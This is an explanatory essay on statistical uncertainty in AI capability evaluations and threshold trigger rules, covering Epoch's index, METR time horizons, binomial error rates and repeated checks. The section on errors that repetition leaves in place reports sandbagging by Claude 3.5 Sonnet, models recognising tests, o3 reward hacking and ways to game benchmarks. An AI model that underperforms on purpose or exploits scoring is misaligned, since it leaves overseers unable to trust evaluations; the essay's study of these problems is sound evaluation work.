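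The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, developed HiBayES for this situation. It is designed to work even with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation (Luettgau et al., 2025). The method is hierarchical, meaning that it groups runs by task and tasks by wider domain. It estimates the variation at all levels together, so the estimate for a task with only three runs also uses results from similar tasks, and a freak result moves towards the average of its group. HiBayES gives a range of plausible values for each quantity, which can stay sensibly wide after ten failures out of ten. However, testers have to assume how tasks in a group vary, and the less data they have, the more the answer depends on that assumption.

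### Many benchmarks on one scale

Combining many benchmarks can reduce the error from any one set of tasks. The research group Epoch AI does this in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) using item response theory, which educational researchers invented to compare students who had sat different exams. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, written with Google DeepMind researchers, describes the earlier work behind the index.

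The method fits three kinds of number at once: a capability C for each model, a difficulty D for each benchmark, and a slope α for each benchmark. The expected score is

μ = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope determines how fast the expected score changes around that point. Epoch AI compares two benchmarks of the same difficulty, 145.4. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 35 more ECI points on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, but about 13 on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21. A given error in the score therefore causes a much smaller error in estimated capability on ARC-AGI than on WeirdML.

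The essay *A benchmark is a sensor* compares a benchmark to an instrument that is sensitive only within a certain range of model strength. Below that range every task is too hard, and above it every task is too easy. In either case, stronger and weaker models get nearly the same score.

Epoch's formulas give a rough estimate of how much precision a benchmark loses towards the ends of its scale. If a benchmark has ARC-AGI's slope and a random error of 10 percentage points in the middle of its range, an expected score of 50% locates a model to within about 2 ECI points (one standard deviation). At 95% this uncertainty grows to more than 4 points, and at 99% to nearly 10. It grows because the curve flattens towards the ends of the scale faster than the random error shrinks under Epoch's assumptions. Ten independent benchmarks of this kind on which a model scores 99% would together locate it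 less precisely than a single one on which it scores 50%.

Epoch guards against the worst cases by including a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%. The strongest models are still the most likely to have many scores near the maximum, and they are also the closest to any capability threshold.

In November 2026 Epoch moved the index to a Bayesian model. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, says that this gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty and allows direct comparisons between models. A Bayesian analysis starts with a wide range of possible values for every quantity and uses the data to estimate how plausible each value is. Epoch now reports the mean of the resulting distribution as a model's ECI, with a 90% interval from the 5th to the 95th percentile. If the distribution is close to normal, this interval extends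 about 1.6 standard deviations either way, so its width is not directly comparable with that of a 95% interval.

Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so neither has an interval, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them. The gap between these anchors sets the scale, so an error in its size matters more the further a model lies beyond it. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report an ECI of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, 24 points above the upper anchor. If the data left the true size of the gap uncertain by 5%, that alone would make Fable's position uncertain by more than a point.

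The new method also needs a rule for perfect scores, because its formula for random error can't produce a score of exactly 100%. Epoch AI lowers these scores to 99.9% before fitting. Tim H (2026) reports in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the choice of replacement value affects the results. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, an expected score of 99.9% corresponds to a capability 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99% corresponds to only 22 points above. The allowance for noise and the model's other scores soften the effect, but the index of a model with several perfect scores still depends partly on the replacement value. An interval computed with a single replacement value leaves this uncertainty out.

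### The width of a time horizon

METR measures capability in units that are easier to picture. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks and averages their successful times. It then has the AI attempt the same tasks and fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

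Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the time horizon, and β determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that chance is one half.

In February 2026 METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the task suite was nearly saturated. It had only 19 software tasks that METR thought would take a human more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. The human times were also more often guesses for long tasks than for short ones. The interval extends much further above the estimate than below it because the suite had too few hard tasks to show where the model would start to fail.

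METR's spring measurement of Claude Mythos Preview had an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had at the time.

This interval, from 8.5 to 55 hours, spans about 2.7 doublings, or nearly ten months of progress if horizons double every 3.6 months. Suppose a policy had set its capability threshold at 20 hours. Developers would have passed it more than five months earlier if the true horizon were at the top of the interval, but would still be more than four months away if it were at the bottom.

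METR builds its intervals by bootstrapping, which means drawing new samples from the existing results and recalculating the horizon each time. It resamples families of related tasks, then tasks, then attempts, so the interval reflects the choice of tasks and random variation between runs, but not uncertainty about the analysis. In a March note, METR (2026) estimated the size of several errors separately.

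| Source of error | Estimated effect on the 50% time horizon |
| --- | --- |
| Choice of tasks | Often a factor of 2 in either direction |
| Shape of the fitted curve | Reasonable alternatives are up to 35% lower for recent models |
| Including publicly available tasks | Usually 5–10%, but leaving them out lowers Opus 4.6 by 40% |
| Noise in the human task times | Correction might lower leading models by about 30%, with anything from 0 to 60% possible |
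| A mistake in the fitting method, since corrected | Correction lowered recent models by up to 20% |

Most of the corrections are downward, so METR's published horizons for the strongest models of early 2026 were probably somewhat too high. Noise in the human times inflates the horizons because the tasks with the longest recorded times are disproportionately ones whose times came out too long by chance, and a model that solves them gets too much credit. The noise is considerable. About 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of the estimated true time, and 80% of researchers' guesses at task length fall within a factor of four.

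Better results can also lower a model's estimated horizon because of how the curve is fitted. When METR took the results for Opus 4.6 and changed every failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes into a success, the estimate fell from 12 hours to 9. The curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there make the fit shallower, and a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. METR (2026) had described a similar problem in January, when it noted that doing better on hard tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon, the task length it completes four times out of five.

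A threshold in hours must therefore also specify a level of reliability. For Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon was a little over an hour, about a tenth of the 50% horizon. Which horizon matters depends on whether a single success would be dangerous or only dependable work would be.

There is some evidence that the intervals are about as wide as they should be. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger suite, and the new estimates generally fell within the old intervals. This was a weak test, because the larger suite grew out of the earlier one and shared many of its tasks.

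In the autumn, Nguyen and Fithian, the outside researchers whose finding on repeated runs appears above, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs to examine whether longer tasks are harder for AI. Overall they are, but difficulty barely rises between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and tasks that take about 30. A model whose horizon goes from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon goes from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both gained a factor of ten. Their method gave better predictions on tasks held out of the fit, and some of its horizons fell outside METR's 95% intervals. The models most affected had horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, well below today's frontier. But Nguyen and Fithian point out that nobody knows whether there is another range, among longer tasks, where difficulty barely rises. If a threshold lay in such a range, a small gain in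 ability could move a model's horizon from well below the threshold to well above it.

The other reanalysis concerns the human times. METR treats each one as exactly known, even where few people tried the task or nobody completed it. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty through the whole calculation, which widened the intervals by 14%. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, whereas most of METR's own corrections lower them. A systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between individual people would multiply or divide horizons by 2.3, equivalent to a little over four months of progress either way at the pace used above.

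The doubling time, by contrast, moved by less than 10% in every variation. This makes sense because an error that multiplies all the human times by the same factor also shifts every horizon by the same factor, which doesn't change the growth rate. ErnestScribbler notes that if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, the error would grow with task length and distort the trend as well. The public data can't settle whether this happened.

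A stable doubling time in the past does not establish the future trend either. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four reasonable models of progress to the data. All four describe the past about equally well, but their forecasts differ widely.

METR published a new version of its measurements on 20 November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that it includes much longer tasks than the old suite, as well as more open-ended ones. The old suite had too few long tasks, which made the intervals so wide, and the new version addresses this. Models did much worse on the open-ended tasks, where success depends on judgement. When asked to design new AI evaluations, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful. The growth in horizons on tasks that a program can check may therefore overstate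 progress in research as a whole, which matters for thresholds such as Anthropic's on automated research.

### Errors that repetition leaves in place

Weak elicitation makes scores too low. Turtayev and colleagues (2024), in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, solved 95% of a set of high-school-level hacking exercises with better prompting, ordinary tools and several attempts per exercise. An earlier team had reached 29%. The later researchers also had newer models, so elicitation accounts for only part of the gap, but 29% was far from the limit of what AI could do on these exercises. To limit this error, METR first tries different tools and set-ups on a small separate group of tasks, and afterwards checks that the model had enough room to work, though neither step can rule out the existence of a better method.

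A model may also do worse on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), the evaluation group Apollo Research gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet an arithmetic test. In one version, the model found a document indicating that a high score would lead its developers to remove its arithmetic ability. Its accuracy was 34%, compared with 99% when the document gave it a reason to do well. This was an older model in an artificial situation, and the result doesn't measure how often sandbagging happens in real tests. But it shows that the error can be large, and running the test more times with the same document would not have reduced it.

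Sandbagging of this kind requires a model to know, or suspect, that it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) showed models conversation transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 92% for the human baseline. A model that recognizes a test might hold back because high scores have consequences, or it might try harder than it would for an ordinary user. Only holding back produces an error in the score, because true capability here means the model's best performance.

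Leaked tasks push scores up, because a model that has seen the answers in training can repeat them, but leakage is hard to establish. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from almost 12 hours to a little over 7. Nearly all of the difference came from four tasks in the RE-Bench set, on which the model did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR also noted that Opus 4.6 was unusually good at this type of task in general. It suspected that the 40% drop mainly illustrates how much a few tasks can change the estimate.

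A developer can raise a score by training on similar material, even if no test tasks have leaked. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks determined the success rate in one important range of task lengths, which makes each worth about 7 percentage points. It also notes that METR had published descriptions of the tasks in the set that most of them came from. Many involved cybersecurity contests, so practice on such contests would lengthen a model's horizon. The resulting skill would be real, but the score would overstate how far it extends to other work.

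Reward hacking, in which a model gets a high mark by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task, also makes scores too high. How common it is depends heavily on the test. In June 2025 METR reported that OpenAI's o3 had done this in about 30% of its runs on RE-Bench, but in fewer than 1% of its runs on a larger suite of software tasks. The rate was high where the model could see how the scoring worked. METR now uses AI models and keywords to flag such runs, and several people review the flagged runs before changing the marks. This correction can make a score too low if the model gets zero for cheating on a task it could have solved honestly.

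The tasks in an evaluation may differ from the danger that the threshold concerns. METR describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than real work because they are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. In a small METR study in August 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the automatic tests on 38% of 18 programming tasks from real projects. METR's staff reviewed a sample of the passing solutions and found none good enough to use as it stood, usually because documentation, testing or code quality fell short. Scores from clean tasks are therefore likely to overstate capability when the danger involves messy work over many weeks.

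For other dangers, they could be too low. Cotra argued in March that AI agents already seemed to have horizons of more than a hundred hours on software tasks with extremely precise specifications, such as writing a compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions). Some cyberattacks are more like these tasks than like the average task in METR's suite, because the attacker can tell at once whether an attempt has worked.

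A general index has the same weakness. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra had an overall ECI of 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. On software benchmarks alone, Astra scored 164 and Fable 167. A trigger rule for automated AI research would have treated either Astra or Fable as the more worrying model, depending on which of Epoch's scales it used.

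We have no reason to expect these biases to cancel out. Leaks are most likely on old public tests, while weak elicitation lowers scores most on new and difficult ones, so the overall bias can change direction when a developer replaces its tests. Testers can roughly estimate how large the bias might be and allow for it. In the invented example, the rule with a 5% chance of a missed crossing triggered at 43.4, assuming no bias. If weak elicitation could be lowering scores by as much as 6 points, the trigger has to move down to 37.4 to keep that chance at or below 5%. Only better elicitation, or good evidence that the effect is smaller, would justify moving it back up.

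## Error rates of a single check against a threshold

When a model either passes or fails each task, we can calculate how often luck alone gives an unbiased test the wrong verdict. Let p be the model's true pass rate, meaning the share it would pass of all tasks of the relevant kind, and suppose a policy sets its capability threshold at a true pass rate of 50%. Testers pick n tasks independently and run each one once. The rule fires if the model passes at least k of them, and k is called the line. The chance that the rule fires is

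P(fire) = Σ C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j = k, k + 1, …, n

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose which j of the n tasks the model passes. Each term is the chance of exactly j passes, and the sum covers every score at or above the threshold.

With 100 tasks and a threshold of 50 passes, a model whose true pass rate is 45% reaches the threshold about 18% of the time, and each of these is a false trigger. A model whose true pass rate is 55% falls below the threshold about 13% of the time, and each of these is a missed trigger. The two error rates differ because a score of exactly 50 counts as reaching the threshold.

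| True pass rate | Chance of firing, line at 50 of 100 | Chance of firing, line at 500 of 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 3% | under 0.1% |
| 45% | 18% | 0.1% |
| 48% | 38% | 11% |
| 50% | 54% | 51% |
| 52% | 69% | 90% |
| 55% | 87% | 99.9% |
| 60% | 98% | over 99.9% |

More tasks make the curve steeper, so the rule separates models near the threshold more reliably. But halving the gap between two models roughly quadruples the number of tasks needed to tell them apart. With a 5% chance of error either way, telling a 45% model from a 55% model takes about 270 tasks, and telling a 48% model from a 52% model takes about 1,700.

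For a model exactly at the threshold, adding tasks does not reduce the chance of a miss. The rule misses the model 46% of the time with 100 tasks and 49% of the time with 1,000. The model's scores fall about equally on either side of 50%, and a longer test only brings them closer to 50%.

To catch such a model reliably, a developer has to lower the line. A line at 42 passes out of 100 tasks misses it about 4% of the time, and a line at 474 out of 1,000 misses it about 5% of the time. The longer test still helps because its line is at 47.4% instead of 42%, so far fewer models that are really below the threshold will reach the line.

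### The burden of proof

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, an assumption that stands unless the data would be very surprising if it were true. By convention, "very surprising" usually means a chance of 5% or less. A developer can assume that a model is below the threshold and trigger the rule only if the score is too high to fit that assumption, or assume that the model has reached the threshold and trigger the rule unless the score is too low to fit.

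With 100 tasks and a threshold of 50%, a company that presumes safety would act if the model passed 59 or more tasks, while a company that presumes danger would act if it passed 42 or more. The two companies would therefore reach opposite verdicts on any score from 42 to 58.

Confidence bounds lead to the same two rules. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the highest true pass rate that would give a score this low at least 5% of the time, and the lower bound is the lowest rate that would give a score this high at least that often. For a model that passes 50 of 100 tasks, the bounds are about 41% and 59%. Firing when the lower bound reaches the threshold amounts to presuming safety, and firing when the upper bound reaches it amounts to presuming danger. Firing on the point estimate, the raw score, presumes neither.

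| True pass rate | Fires on lower bound (59 passes) | Fires on point estimate (50 passes) | Fires on upper bound (42 passes) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 35% | under 0.1% | 0.1% | 9% |
| 40% | under 0.1% | 3% | 38% |
| 45% | 0.3% | 18% | 76% |
| 50% | 4% | 54% | 96% |
| 55% | 24% | 87% | 99.7% |
| 60% | 62% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 65% | 91% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

These rules use the data equally well but trade false alarms against misses differently. The lower-bound rule almost never fires falsely, but it misses a 55% model three times out of four. The upper-bound rule almost never misses that model, but it fires on a 45% model three times out of four. Which rule is preferable depends on how harmful each kind of error is.

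The presumption matters more when the test has fewer tasks. With ten tasks, the two presumptions disagree about every score from 2 to 8. With four tasks, no score is unlikely enough to overturn either presumption, because a model exactly at the threshold would pass all four about 6% of the time and fail all four equally often. A developer that presumed safety could therefore run four tasks on every model without ever triggering its rule.

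Presuming danger gives a developer that wants to avoid needless safeguards a reason to test more, whereas presuming safety gives it a reason to test less. This seems to me a strong practical argument for presuming danger.

Anthropic presumed danger in its decision on Claude Opus 4, whereas waiting for a working exploit would mean presuming safety. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has taken an intermediate position. It thinks the argument that a system is not capable enough to be dangerous is a good one for systems with low enough capabilities, but that confidence in it should fall as test results approach the threshold.

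### When every run fails

A 50% threshold would be far too high for some dangers. If a model could design a working weapon in one attempt out of a hundred, that might be enough for a user willing to keep trying. For such dangers, testers want to show that the success rate is below some small limit, and the best result they can get is a series of runs with no successes.

If the true success rate is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the upper bound on p, which is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies it to tests for harmful outputs, and the arithmetic is the same for dangerous tasks. Ruling out a success rate of 1% takes 299 failures in a row, ruling out 0.1% takes 2,995, and ruling out 0.01% takes nearly 30,000.

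Ruling out a 1% success rate takes 299 runs if none succeed and 473 if one does. A model below that limit, with a true success rate of 0.5%, has about a 78% chance of succeeding at least once in 299 runs, so the 299-run test would usually fail to clear it. The test would fail to clear even a model at 0.1% about a quarter of the time.

A test's power is its chance of reaching a conclusion when that conclusion is true. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi require testers to establish that a capability is absent. Their null hypothesis is that the success rate is at least p₀, a limit taken from the safety policy. They derive exact tests and power curves for k successes in n independent trials. Applying these to published data, they find that several widely cited evaluations reporting that a model lacked a capability were underpowered at the limits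 implied by those evaluations' policy claims.

An underpowered negative finding may still be correct. But the ten failures out of ten in the earlier example support only the claim that the model usually fails, which is much weaker than the claim that it can't do the task.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also correct for testing several capabilities at once. Their simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate by the number of capabilities. With five capabilities, the permitted error rate for each falls from 5% to 1%, and ruling out a 1% success rate would take 459 runs without a success for each capability. They show that stopping early can save up to 40% of the trials on average when the capability is absent.

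#### How much a clean sheet should change anyone's mind

Kaur uses a likelihood ratio to measure how strongly a result favours one hypothesis over another, which a confidence bound doesn't show. The ratio is the chance of the result under one hypothesis divided by its chance under the other. Suppose a model's success rate is either 1% or 0.5%. Having no successes in 520 runs is about 14 times as likely at 0.5%, so it is good evidence for the lower rate. If the rate is instead either 0.1% or 0.05%, the same result is only 1.3 times as likely at the lower rate. It is then very weak evidence, because a model with either rate would usually produce it.

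One success in 520 runs can favour either the higher or the lower rate, depending on which rates are compared. Between 0.1% and 0.05%, it favours the higher rate by a factor of about 1.5, which is slightly stronger evidence than zero successes would give for the lower rate. Between 1% and 0.5%, it favours the lower rate, because a model with a 1% success rate would succeed about five times on average.

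Evidence can also be improved without a larger test. In Kaur's illustrative example, an expert campaign would succeed 90% of the time if the model were dangerous and 10% of the time if it weren't. One failed campaign cuts the odds that the model is dangerous by a factor of nine, which is about as much evidence as 4,400 clean prompts provide for choosing between rates of 0.1% and 0.05%. The 90% is difficult to know, because testers have to try the campaign on a model that they already know has the capability. Kaur notes that laboratories often build such models but almost never report how often their methods succeed on them.

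The runs also have to be independent. If an expert sends a hundred prompts, adjusting each to the last answer, that is one campaign, not a hundred independent trials. Prompts built from a few templates also provide less evidence than the same number of independent prompts. In one of Kaur's examples, prompts come in families of 25 with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, and the test provides only about 29% as much information as it would if the prompts were independent. By that rough measure, 299 clean runs would count as about 88 independent ones, and the upper bound would rise from 1% to a little over 3%.

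### Scores close to the line

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports two virology tests in which a model works through the design of a complex process for acquiring a pathogen. Anthropic considers a score above 0.80 notable. On one of these tests, Claude Opus 4.6 had scored 0.79, and Mythos Preview scored 0.81.

The written results give neither the number of runs nor an error bar for this task, so readers cannot calculate from them how likely either score was to fall on the wrong side of the threshold. In a hypothetical case where single runs had a standard deviation of 0.05 and Anthropic averaged ten of them, the standard error would be about 0.016, which is more than the distance from either score to the threshold. The standard error of the difference between the models would be about 0.022, so the difference of 0.02 could easily be due to chance. Placing a score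 of 0.81 above 0.80 with 95% confidence would take about 68 such runs.

Anthropic ran its automated tests on several snapshots of the model, saved at different points in training, and reported the highest score. This is a sensible way to estimate the most a model can do, but the highest of several noisy scores tends to be above that snapshot's true average. If Anthropic had tested five snapshots, each with a true average of 0.79 and a standard error of 0.016, the highest score would have averaged about 0.81.

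Little depended on this result. Both models scored far above the line on the other virology task (0.91 and 0.94). Anthropic wrote that it was hard to be confident whether Mythos Preview had crossed the broader threshold for known biological and chemical weapons, and it applied strong safeguards regardless. If the 0.80 line had been the only criterion, the two models would have received opposite treatment even though their scores might be statistically indistinguishable.

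Anthropic also got a borderline result when it tested Claude Opus 4.6 on 45 hard programming problems. The threshold was an average of more than half the problems (22.5) solved over ten trials. The model averaged 21.24, which is 2.8 percentage points below the threshold.

Whether 2.8 points is a comfortable margin depends on what the 45 problems represent. The estimates here assume that success varies between tasks and runs as it did in the earlier GPT-5 example, where a third of tasks always succeeded, a third always failed and the rest succeeded half the time. If only these 45 problems matter, the standard error over ten trials is about 1.4 points, and a model exactly at the threshold would score this low only about 2% of the time. But Anthropic's threshold concerned most of the tasks that would take one of its entry-level engineers two to eight hours, and the 45 problems are a small sample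 of such work. The standard error is then about 6.2 points, and a model exactly at the threshold would score this low about a third of the time, so an upper-bound rule would have triggered.

On a different suite of research tasks, Anthropic reversed the burden of proof. It set a conservative rule-out threshold of 0.6, and a higher score would only call for closer scrutiny. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.604 and Opus 4.6 scored 0.6124. These margins are so narrow that either model could have scored below 0.6 on a repeat run, but the threshold already allowed for error, and crossing it committed the company to very little.

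AI developers often don't report the counts behind their harm rates. In nine public documents from developers, Kaur found only one result that gave both the exact number of harmful cases and the exact number of trials. The exact bounds in this section require only those two numbers, which the developer has when the test ends.

### Twelve successes out of twelve

Some results are far from the threshold. In November 2026, AISI tested OpenAI's latest models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that is AISI's hardest cyber range. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the network had stronger security than earlier ranges and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

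Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports 12 successes out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. The rule for unbroken failure also works for unbroken success. The lower bound is the success rate p at which n successes in a row would have a 5% chance, so pⁿ = 0.05. This gives 78% for 12 successes and 76% for 11. These results rule out a model that succeeds half the time, which would manage 12 in a row about once in 4,000 attempts, but not one that fails one time in six.

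GPT-6 Astra has one run fewer because an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped its twelfth, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) explains. Leaving that run out is fair if the problem was unrelated to the model's performance. Counting it as a failure would lower the bound from 76% to 66%, still well above an even chance. If GPT-5.6 Sol also had 12 attempts, its upper bound would be 22%, so luck can't plausibly explain the gap between the generations.

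All of these bounds apply only to success on Zero Energy under AISI's conditions. The models' cyber safeguards were off, no security team was defending the network, and EconoTimes reports that a configuration error gave the models access to some internal resources beyond the intended boundary. Repeating the run 12 times doesn't show how the models would perform against other networks. Zero Energy is only one hardened network, and one success out of one rules out only success rates below 5%. The case for a high success rate against hardened networks in general therefore depends on how typical Zero Energy is, which security experts would have to judge because it can't be calculated from the binomial formula.

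### Succeeding once or succeeding reliably

The Astra models solved Zero Energy on every attempt, which leaves little room to dispute what it means to "solve" that range. Earlier results were less clear. AISI reported that a version of Claude Mythos Preview solved an easier range, The Last Ones, in 6 of 10 attempts and another, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 solved The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

Suppose a model's true success rate is 30%. A rule that fires on any success in ten attempts would fire 97% of the time, while a rule that requires success in more than half of them would fire about 5% of the time. The choice of rule therefore largely determines the result, but a policy that refers only to a model being "able to" carry out an attack doesn't specify which rule to use. EconoTimes's paraphrase of OpenAI's Critical threshold refers to turning high-level objectives into novel, end-to-end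 attacks on hardened targets, and it includes no success rate.

Developers and testers report both kinds of figure. For its cyber challenges, Anthropic used pass@30, which counts a challenge as solved if at least one of 30 attempts succeeds. A model with a 2.3% chance per attempt has an even chance of passing such a challenge. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, reports that the model solved 20 of 22 narrow challenges (91%) at least once and had an average success rate of 59% on a separate suite of longer scenarios. Part of the difference between the two percentages could come from how successes were counted, rather than from the model being better at the narrow challenges.

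Which figure matters depends on how the harm would happen. An attacker who can retry cheaply and unnoticed needs only one success. Constantin reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168. At that price, a model that succeeded one time in ten would cost about $1,700 per break-in on average. Against a company with an alert security team, a failed attempt might end the campaign, so reliability matters much more. Reliability also matters for automated research, where a model that does a task correctly one time in ten saves little work if nobody can tell which time.

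If an attacker needs only one success, testers can use the number of attempts available to the attacker to set a limit on the success rate. An attacker who gets m attempts has a chance of 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ of succeeding at least once. To be 95% confident that this chance is below one half, testers need about 4.3 × m runs with no successes. That means 44 runs for an attacker with 10 attempts and 433 for one with 100. Testers who run a task fewer times than a determined attacker would can't rule out the danger by counting failures, and need either a more discriminating test or other evidence.

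## How false triggers accumulate over repeated checks

A single score pushed over the threshold by noise is enough to set off a trigger rule. Developers repeat their checks on every new model, on snapshots saved during training and on several test suites. Even if each check is unlikely to produce a false trigger, a long series of checks can easily produce one.

To see the effect by itself, suppose that true capability never changes. (In reality it rises, which changes the chances at every check.) In the invented example, the rule fires at 50 and scores have a standard deviation of 4, so a model with a true capability of 43.4 has a 5% chance of a false trigger. Imagine a developer that builds twelve such models in a row. If α is the chance of a false trigger at one check, the chance of no trigger at that check is 1 − α. With independent errors, the chance of no trigger in k checks is (1 −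 α)ᵏ, so

P(at least one false trigger) = 1 − (1 − α)ᵏ

For twelve checks at 5% each, this comes to 46%.

| Independent checks | 1% chance at each | 5% chance at each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1% | 5% |
| 5 | 5% | 23% |
| 12 | 11% | 46% |
| 20 | 18% | 64% |
| 60 | 45% | 95% |

A developer reaches sixty checks with only five models, four snapshots of each and three test suites.

Drug regulators have dealt with this problem for decades, because a company that measures a drug's effect in many ways may find a benefit by luck. EMEA's *Points to Consider on Multiplicity Issues in Clinical Trials* (2002), from Europe's medicines regulator, gives an example in which five independent tests, each with a 2.5% chance of a false positive, have a 12% chance of producing at least one. The FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), from the American regulator, gives a figure of about 22% for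 ten such tests and notes that the increase can be smaller when the tests are correlated.

### Checks that share an error

The figure of 46% assumes that every check draws a completely new error. If a developer gives all twelve models the same tasks, and those tasks happen to be too easy, all twelve scores will be too high. We can represent this by splitting the error into two parts:

εᵢ = σ(√ρ · Z + √(1 − ρ) · eᵢ)

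Z is a standard normal error that all the checks share, eᵢ is a standard normal error drawn anew at each check, and ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two checks. Once the tasks are fixed, Z acts like the bias b.

If we knew Z, the checks would be independent and the simple formula would apply. We don't, so we have to average over its possible values:

P(at least one false trigger) = 1 − ∫ Φ((a − √ρ z)/√(1 − ρ))ᵏ φ(z) dz

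φ is the standard normal curve, and Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. The distance from true capability up to the threshold, in standard deviations, is a, which equals 1.645 when a single check has a 5% chance of a false trigger. The results for twelve checks at 5% each are as follows.

| Correlation between errors | Chance of at least one false trigger | Average number of false triggers when there is at least one |
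| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 46% | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 27% | 2.2 |
| 0.8 | 16% | 3.7 |
| 1 | 5% | 12 |

Multiplying the last two columns gives 0.6 in every row, apart from rounding. Twelve checks, each with a 5% chance of a false trigger, produce 0.6 false triggers on average whether or not they share an error. A shared error groups the false triggers into fewer series of checks.

Correlated errors produce fewer series with a false trigger, but they also tend to make a wrong verdict persist. If errors are independent, a developer that has just had a false trigger has a 5% chance of another at the next check of an equally capable model. That chance rises to about 24% with a correlation of 0.5 and to 100% with wholly shared error, so the repeated false triggers would look like confirmation of the first.

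Correlated errors also make a missed crossing more likely to stay missed. Suppose a model is far enough past the threshold that a single check misses it 20% of the time. Three checks with independent errors would all miss it less than 1% of the time. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, all three would miss it about 5% of the time, and if the error were entirely shared, they would all miss it 20% of the time.

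A correlation of 0.5 is realistic for different models tested on the same tasks, since Miller's range for leading models is 0.3 to 0.7. Over that range, the chance of a false trigger in twelve checks falls from about 34% to 20% as the correlation rises. The correlation can be much higher for repeated tests of one model. In the earlier example of 50 tasks with six runs each, nearly all the error came from the choice of tasks, so two tests of the same model would have a correlation of about 0.92. Snapshots from a single training run are probably closer to this case, so twenty snapshots provide far fewer than twenty independent chances of a false trigger. Repeated checks on one model as data accumulate also share most of their error, and need their own formulas.

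### Any, all or most

A developer with several tests has to decide how many must come out positive before the rule fires. The table below compares the options for three tests. Each test comes out positive for a certain safe model 5% of the time and negative for a certain dangerous model 20% of the time.

| Rule | False triggers, independent errors | False triggers, correlation 0.5 | Misses, independent errors | Misses, correlation 0.5 |
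| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One test only | 5% | 5% | 20% | 20% |
| Any of three | 14% | 12% | 0.8% | 5% |
| Two of three | 0.7% | 2.7% | 10% | 16% |
| All three | 0.01% | 0.5% | 49% | 39% |

With independent errors, the two-of-three rule produces fewer false triggers and fewer misses than a single test, because it uses three times as much evidence. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, it keeps only part of that advantage. The all-three rule almost never fires falsely but misses the dangerous model about half the time. The FDA makes the same point about drugs, noting that if two independent tests each have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, requiring both to succeed reduces the chance to 64%. EMEA notes that in the worst case, the chance of a miss under such a rule is the sum of the individual chances, which would be 60% for the all-three rule.

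The choice of rule depends on what the tests measure as well as on their error rates. If any of three skills would be dangerous by itself, the rule should trigger when any test is positive. If the danger requires all three skills, a model that truly lacks one of them is safe. If all three tests are noisy measurements of one skill, a two-of-three rule or a simple average makes more sense.

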